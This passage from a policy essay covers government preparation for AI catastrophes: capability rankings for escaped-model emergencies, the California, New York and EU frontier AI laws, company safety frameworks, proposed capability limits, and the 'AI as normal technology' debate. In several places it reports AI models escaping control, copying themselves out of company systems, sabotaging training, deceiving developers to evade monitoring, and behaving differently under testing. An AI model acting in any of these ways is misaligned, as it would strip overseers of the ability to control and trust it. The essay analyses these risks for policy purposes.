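This is a problem for the no-regret rule, which scores each capability separately, as if a government could buy the top three and get most of the benefit. For the hardest loss-of-control scenarios, the pilot suggests that the top three would achieve almost nothing without the other nine. A government acting on this finding would fund a complete set of capabilities for at least one type of emergency, including some that rank low. However, the raters may have been too strict about what counts as necessary, since containing even half the copies of an escaped model might gain valuable time.

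All of these numbers are very uncertain. Four of the five authors assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two rating each judgement, and the team says its rankings are tentative. The team did the work in a summer research programme, had no evidence from past loss-of-control emergencies to check its judgements against, and had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios. It also tried using language models as raters, but they would first need to be checked against experts.

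A government could gather more ratings with modest effort. A full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells. If three experts each spent 15 minutes on every cell, the work would take about 1,400 hours in total, less than one person's working year. The ratings would still be opinions, but officials could see where the experts disagreed.

### Whether the probabilities have gone

When probabilities are left out, the number of scenarios of each kind still weights the results, much as probabilities would. Suppose an official splits the engineered pandemic in the invented table into two scenarios, a deliberate attack and a laboratory accident. The vaccine factory now scores 2 under both rules and overtakes the data-centre shutdown, although nothing about the world has changed. The 12 terrorism scenarios on the American list presumably had the same effect on a much larger scale.

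Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that counting every scenario equally is "a stance and not neutrality", and they see fixed questions as a way to make the bias visible. Fixed questions are an improvement on picking scenarios by hand, but someone still has to choose the questions and the four types of threat. The grid also gives each type roughly the same weight. A minister who thinks a biological attack is 20 times as likely as an AI-assisted seizure of power would get a ranking that treats the two almost alike.

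In the invented table, the crisis team comes first whatever probability officials assign to each scenario, because it earns a point wherever either of the other capabilities does. Officials who disagree completely about AI could therefore still agree to set it up. They would find it harder to agree on what comes second, because the choice between the shutdown and the vaccine factory depends on how much they worry about escaped models compared with pandemics.

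The pilot doesn't show which of its own rankings are this robust. Most of its rules produced nearly the same order, which gives Mengesha and colleagues some confidence in the results. They suggest that a government might therefore act before agreeing on its attitude to risk. But the rules overlap a good deal, since each requires a capability to be at least partly effective, and they all count the same scenarios equally. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the order would hold under different weights. This would be easy to test by doubling or halving the weight of each type of threat and seeing which capabilities stay near the top.

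### From a list to a budget

The method leaves out costs, so even a perfect ranking would not show a government how to divide its money, a limit Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave the capabilities a country already has to a separate audit, so a crisis team would top the list even in a country that already has an excellent one.

Suppose the crisis team costs £5 million, the shutdown system £50 million and the vaccine factory £500 million. A budget the size of the AI Security Institute's, about £66 million a year, would pay for the first two. Their value for money depends on their cost, the lives they would save and the likelihood of the scenarios they address. If the shutdown system would save a million lives in an escape and the factory would save 200,000 in a pandemic, the shutdown system would save 20,000 lives per million pounds in its scenario and the factory 400 in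 its own. Ignoring the harm that a shutdown would do, the factory is better value only if the pandemic is more than 50 times as likely as the escape.

Comparing options this way still requires a judgement about probability, but an easier one. Officials only have to decide whether a pandemic is more than 50 times as likely as an escape, not whether the chance of an escape is 1% or 0.01%. They may agree on the ratio even when they disagree about both probabilities, and if they don't, they at least know what they disagree about. A sensible process would use the capability method to find the options and then compare the expensive ones in this way.

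The case for the cheapest measures barely depends on the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking which contacts the government already has with AI companies, their suppliers and regulators in allied countries. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, although they needed them from the start. Britain could take both steps without reclassifying AI or creating a new agency. It normally assigns each risk to a lead department, so the first step would be to decide which department is responsible for an escaped AI model.

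## Laws that require companies to plan for catastrophe

Governments depend on developers for most of their information about AI models, even when they know which department would handle an escaped model. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. These laws legally require the frontier safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, but let each company decide much of what its plan contains.

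### From promises to duties

Companies face few consequences for breaking voluntary promises. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised to share the results of its safety evaluations. It then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. According to the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers wanted the law because not all major developers reported enough to protect the public, even though they already published frameworks as "an industry best practice".

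Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary). The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws.

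The European Union set out companies' duties in the AI Act, then had independent experts draft a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals with catastrophe. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

### Who must plan, and for what

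Both state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, could do that many in about four months. These developers must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also write a framework. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a framework.

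The AI Act has no revenue threshold, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

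California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
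- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 people is far below the 1,000 deaths in Britain's risk register, but the other conditions exclude many large harms. If a gang used a model to attack a power grid and directed every step, the attack could do $5 billion of damage and still fall outside the definition, because people were supervising the model. A hundred separate attacks that each did $50 million of damage wouldn't count either, since no single incident would pass $1 billion.

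The European definition is broader and vaguer. A systemic risk is one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Signatories must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also consider a longer list of risks, including threats to fundamental rights and concentration of power.

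### What companies must write and report

The table summarizes the main duties for large developers. In the last column, the fines come from the AI Act and the other details come mostly from the code.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | Public framework, reviewed every year | Public framework, reviewed every year | Framework for the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
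| **New models** | Public report with a summary of the risk assessment | The same | Report to the AI Office on why the risk is acceptable |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
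| **Start date** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Both state laws require a company's framework to cover ten topics. These include how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages models that it uses only internally. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

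Under the state laws, companies publish most of the information, while under the European code they send most of it to the regulator. California's emergency office receives incident reports, as well as summaries of the risks from internal models every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. In New York, the state has to agree to the schedule. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendment, also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, whose costs the large developers must cover, and lets it write further rules. This power may turn out to be the biggest difference between the two state laws, because New York could ask for more information without passing a new statute.

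In both states, a company has to report the theft of model weights only once it leads to death or injury. Signatories of the European code promise to report the theft itself within five days of learning about it. They also promise to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. A reasonable suspicion that their model was involved is enough for these periods to begin.

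The states require a report before any harm occurs in only one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This requirement doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

These deadlines start only once the company has discovered the incident or has good reason to suspect it. California partly makes up for this by forbidding developers to retaliate against employees who reveal a serious danger, but it protects only employees whose job involves managing these risks.

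### Security, staff and computing power

The state laws require a company to describe how it protects unreleased weights but set no minimum level of protection. The code requires signatories to protect their models at least against insiders and non-state outside groups. It defines such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, while the draft SL5 standard assumes an attack by 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. Signatories must also consider other attackers they expect, which could include states, but the code leaves that judgement to them.

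Signatories keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, limit how fast data can leave, check the backgrounds of staff with access and, where appropriate, hire outsiders to test their defences. They can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The code's definition of "insiders" includes AI models, so companies must also try to stop a model from copying itself out of their systems or sabotaging the training of another model.

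A company does not have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it also means each new open-weight model exempts some other companies from the security rules.

Measure 8.2 of the code requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks". It is more specific about the kinds of resources than the Seoul pledge, which refers to "sufficient resources", but no more specific about the amount. If a company uses 6% of its research computing for safety, as Anthropic did for a week in July 2026, a regulator would struggle to prove that 6% is inappropriate.

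The code is more useful on testing. It calls for evaluation teams to have enough computing power and engineering support, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. It gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks, and an official can check whether a team had that long. The experts who led the drafting also wanted the EU to hire far more people, bringing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

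### What the EU has postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

The duties the code explains, those for general-purpose models, follow a separate timetable. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, so developers of the most advanced models must already report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin to enforce these duties. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled. A separate duty to report incidents involving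 high-risk systems presumably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

The possible fines also differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. By comparison, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares in November.

### How good the plans are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and divided the criteria into four equally weighted groups. A framework's score on each criterion ranges from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

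Anthropic came first with 34%, for the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. OpenAI came second with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The final column below combines the best score any company received on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 22% | 47% |
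| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% | 21% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 38% | 27% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 35% | 12% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **33%** | **20%** | **54%** |

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not how safe they are. A company may do more or less than it promises, and a threshold can score well even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than written frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

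Nearly all the companies share the same gaps, and these are more informative than the ranking. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of danger that aren't already on its list. None said how likely a given amount of harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, and none set a clear numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as allowing at most 1% of jailbreaks to succeed. All 12 scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Within risk reduction, companies scored lowest on measures against loss of control, with a median of 6%, because they mostly described research they hoped to do.

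### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it could remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks by automating them from beginning to end against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI describes security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. It promises to halt further development at Critical until it has adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision.

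Under its framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is higher than the one in California's SB 53. A biological attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under the law but would fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company can meet both standards by also preparing for smaller disasters, but a plan designed around thousands of deaths might not cover them.

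Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but does not define severe harm. Its main strength is that it matches these levels to RAND's security levels and explains each match, which few other companies do.

Google DeepMind loosened some of its commitments between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and lets the company justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors already offer. Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect learning, but that outsiders can't tell whether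 they do if the company gives no reasons. SB 53's rule on justifying changes should help.

### Different thresholds for the same danger

Two careful companies may disagree about whether the same model is dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy put off setting one, and version 3.0 dropped the category, although the company still tests its models for cyberattack abilities.

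Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the harm rises to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million.

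They then adjust the added harm for how the company releases the model. If limiting it to vetted customers cuts the added harm by three-quarters, the figure falls to $40 million. A common limit of $100 million would allow the restricted release but not the public one. Accounting for access is an advantage over thresholds that consider only the model's abilities, because a potential victim's risk depends just as much on who can use the model.

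The inputs are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe many of their other values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set any number. They have more success with automated research. They propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal rate and checking whether a model breaks the trend, and they think this method could cover all three companies' thresholds.

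Common thresholds would also affect when companies have to act. OpenAI's framework includes a threshold at which AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, or five times as fast. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace. If the pace tripled, Anthropic would have to act, but OpenAI would not yet have reached its threshold.

### A plan, but not necessarily a good one

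A California Assembly analysis of an early draft of SB 53 said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. This is largely true of the final law too. A company must explain how it sets thresholds, but it can set them very high. It must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to accept their conclusions.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The audits that lawmakers removed from the bill would have given the state more regular evidence.

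California's law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own. A company that promises to test its models every three months breaks its framework if it tests them after four, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found such language throughout the frameworks, especially where companies describe when they would pause. A company can also keep its legally required plan separate from its voluntary one. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

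California's approach is defensible because nobody yet knows what an adequate plan for loss of control would contain, and a statute that prescribed one in 2025 might have locked in a bad answer. Publication at least lets outsiders compare plans and embarrass the companies with weak ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that California's choices in implementing the law will matter well beyond the state.

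This defence works better for technical thresholds than for governance. Companies could raise their governance scores from a median of 20% to 75% just by copying one another. Board risk committees, independent audits and chief risk officers already exist in banking and aviation, so lawmakers could require them now and leave the technical thresholds open until the science improves.

The European code comes closer to requiring an adequate plan. Signatories must set measurable risk levels, include a safety margin, and stop developing, selling or using a model if they can't show that its risks are acceptable. Signatories still choose the levels and are the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable, but the AI Office sees their reasoning and can challenge it.

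### The proposals of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the two leading American developers proposed rules that would go beyond planning. Amodei called for federal legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

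If a new model speeds up research enough to produce its successor in two months, a company could be using the successor before outsiders have finished evaluating the first model. Reports can't solve this problem, but a 90-day waiting period would give evaluators time to finish. The wait would help less if they had too few staff or no power to extend it.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They would therefore need safeguards before building a model that exceeded the current limit, whereas under an if-then commitment they add safeguards when a model turns out to be dangerous.

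Such limits need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If it improves to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power, and companies can compare results on the same text much more easily than they can compare their current thresholds.

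Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning. That method rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model a much better hacker or researcher without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep training this way without breaking the rules.

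Kaplan's criticism seems to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but not as one of several. A sudden improvement in perplexity could still be a reason to look at a model more closely.

### Regulatory capture and the new Congress

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a large company is seeking rules that serve its own interests, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were also poorly received outside Anthropic. However, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September.

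Sacks's criticism is fair for some of the proposals, because a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a start-up may not be able to. Lawmakers can address this by exempting smaller developers, as California does, or by paying for the evaluations. His criticism applies less to the waiting period, because a delay after each much stronger model would most burden the companies that build the strongest models. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details of the proposals, but it does not show that the rules would fail to reduce the risk.

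Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. His administration has so far preferred making agreements with companies to regulating them.

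A compromise could also weaken the existing state rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress adopted SB 53's requirements as a national standard and barred states from going further, New York could lose its 72-hour deadline and its new office's power to write stricter rules.

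## The argument that planning is premature

Some critics think it is too early to build laws and institutions around AI catastrophes that may never happen. The most developed case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider extinction probabilities too unreliable to guide policy, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society and stayed under human control. If AI follows the same pattern, they argue, governments will have time to deal with problems as they appear, and drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do more harm than good.

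### Slow adoption and ordinary control

The argument starts from the difference between inventing something and using it. A company can improve a model in months, but other companies then have to build products with it, and their customers have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

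Adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected doctors' own diagnoses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary institutions to keep control as AI spreads. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power it has. A bank could use a very capable model but give it access only to the files it needs, log its actions and cut it off automatically if it moved money in unusual ways. Companies have a commercial reason to take such precautions, because unreliable AI loses customers, and regulators can intervene where that isn't enough. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious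 Waymo took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that takes orders too literally to fail at small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones. A system that only pretended to be obedient might do the small jobs correctly, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

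### Restricting who has powerful AI

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism concerns "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models and bans on open-weight releases. Such policies may be necessary if superintelligence is coming, since a government can watch five companies more easily than 5,000. But Narayanan and Kapoor think these policies make the world more fragile if AI is a normal technology. A flaw in one dominant model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. Only employees of a few companies could study the best models closely, and people defending hospitals or power grids might lose access to them.

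Nonproliferation is also hard to enforce. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore need ever stricter controls.

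In this argument, a measure is more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens those who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, California's SB 53 is mild, because legislators passed it in the usual way and it mainly requires companies to write plans and report incidents. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training runs would go further, although Congress would have to approve it.

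### The planning they favour

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for AI disasters, mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They divide the work into four groups:

- strengthening institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, technical staff in government, transparency rules and international cooperation
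- direct protection, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and defences against known risks
- spreading power more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help however AI develops. The fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

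Their 2026 essay is more specific. It recommends AI-assisted security testing of the systems that run schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who find flaws in them. Against biological attacks, it recommends better screening of orders for synthetic biology and tracking access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts would also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. Britain could put most of these measures into a resilience plan without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

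JD Vance made a different objection at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false tradeoff". They note that a 2000 US law helped online commerce by making electronic signatures valid, and that clear federal rules in 2016 encouraged the use of small drones. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Vance and the two researchers would probably all oppose a licensing system for models, but Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules and audits that a government trying to avoid regulation might reject.

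### Evidence that comes too late

The "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report* is a partial reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI's abilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments can therefore act too early or wait too long, and calling a plan premature draws attention only to the first mistake. Both critics know the problem well, since Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

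Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that governments can produce evidence themselves. They propose that governments fund research into how attackers actually use AI, monitor AI failures, and tell researchers which findings would be useful to policymakers. This would shorten the wait for evidence, but some may still be unavailable when officials need it, especially if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

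Even clear evidence can come too late to use. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and clear warning comes one year before the harm. A government that waits for the warning finishes two years too late. Waiting works only if

warning time ≥ building time

A government can improve its chances by getting earlier warnings or shortening the building time. Suppose the safeguard costs $10 billion. The first $500 million pays for two years of design, permits and training, and construction then takes one year. The government could do the preparatory work now and start construction only if a warning comes.

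Suppose also that the disaster would cost $100 billion, that the finished safeguard would prevent it, and that a real danger has an 80% chance of giving a year's clear warning. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

wait = 100p

first step now = 0.5 + p × (0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 100) = 0.5 + 27.6p

build everything now = 10

| Chance that the danger is real | Wait | First step now | Build everything now |
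|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **$0.1 billion** | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | **$1.9 billion** | $10 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | **$6.0 billion** | $10 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $14.3 billion | **$10 billion** |

In this invented example, the first step is the best choice if the chance of the danger is between about 0.7% and 34%, so two officials who put the chance at 1% and 30% could agree on that step. Someone who thinks the danger is nearly impossible should wait, and someone who thinks it is more likely than not should build the whole safeguard.

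The first step has to shorten the delay enough for the safeguard to be ready in time. If it left 18 months of construction instead of 12, the safeguard would be six months late and the $500 million would be wasted. False alarms would also make this option more expensive, since each could lead to $9.5 billion of unnecessary building.

A government may need only days to ask a company to delay a model, so it loses less by waiting for evidence than it would with measures that take years, such as training inspectors, protecting hospitals and building a secure data centre. Lead times are therefore a better argument for starting Narayanan and Kapoor's own resilience programme early than for restricting AI early, unless the restrictions need an enforcement system that doesn't exist yet.

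*Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), makes a related case for building government capacity early. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will bring a transition as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that the benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades, but they also want more technical expertise in government, so the disagreement about timing hardly matters for that first step.

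### Slow adoption and fast mathematics

The economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

That month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this gap between test scores and useful work.

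AI's mathematical results are harder to fit into their account. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had mostly worked from a single prompt per problem.

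Less than a year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written an essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), with researchers who expect much faster change. Both sides expected that AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, both sides' forecast has already failed.

The failure weakens the claim about adoption less, because a computer can check a proof, and using one doesn't require an organisation such as a hospital to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor had always expected faster progress in areas such as chess, where a system can practise easily and mistakes do no harm. After the disappointing release of GPT-5 drew some readers to their view, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these readers might have misunderstood it. An impressive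 release doesn't refute the view by itself either.

However, *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that slow adoption and gradual early effects do not show that AI will continue to behave like past technologies. One would expect to see Furman's figures whether AI stays normal or is about to speed up sharply once it can automate research. The post accepts that the two researchers' policy conclusions may still be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology cannot risk slowing down its own defences.

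AI can also be dangerous before it is widely adopted. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), asked whether AI is normal at all. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but worries about dangerous abilities that surprise even developers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so they rely instead on defenders getting the same tools and using them well.

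In 2025 they had also argued that AI's risks come mainly from its use, not its development. The Hugging Face break-in and the false police tip count against this, because both happened during the companies' own tests and internal work, with no customer involved.

### Control inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. The report doesn't establish exactly how common these doubts are, but they deserve some weight because the employees know the models and many would presumably profit from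 releasing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that caution is working, since Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. They could add that ordinary engineering would have prevented some of the incidents, including those that followed Anthropic's configuration error. This is fair, but it also means that one of the world's most safety-conscious developers did not reliably apply basic precautions, which makes it hard to be confident that thousands of less specialised companies will do better.

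The argument against restricting access has held up better, at least on feasibility. Open-weight models are close enough to the leading models that controlling a few American companies would probably only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. But refusing to restrict access does not guarantee that power stays dispersed, because companies are already keeping their strongest models to themselves even without a licensing law.

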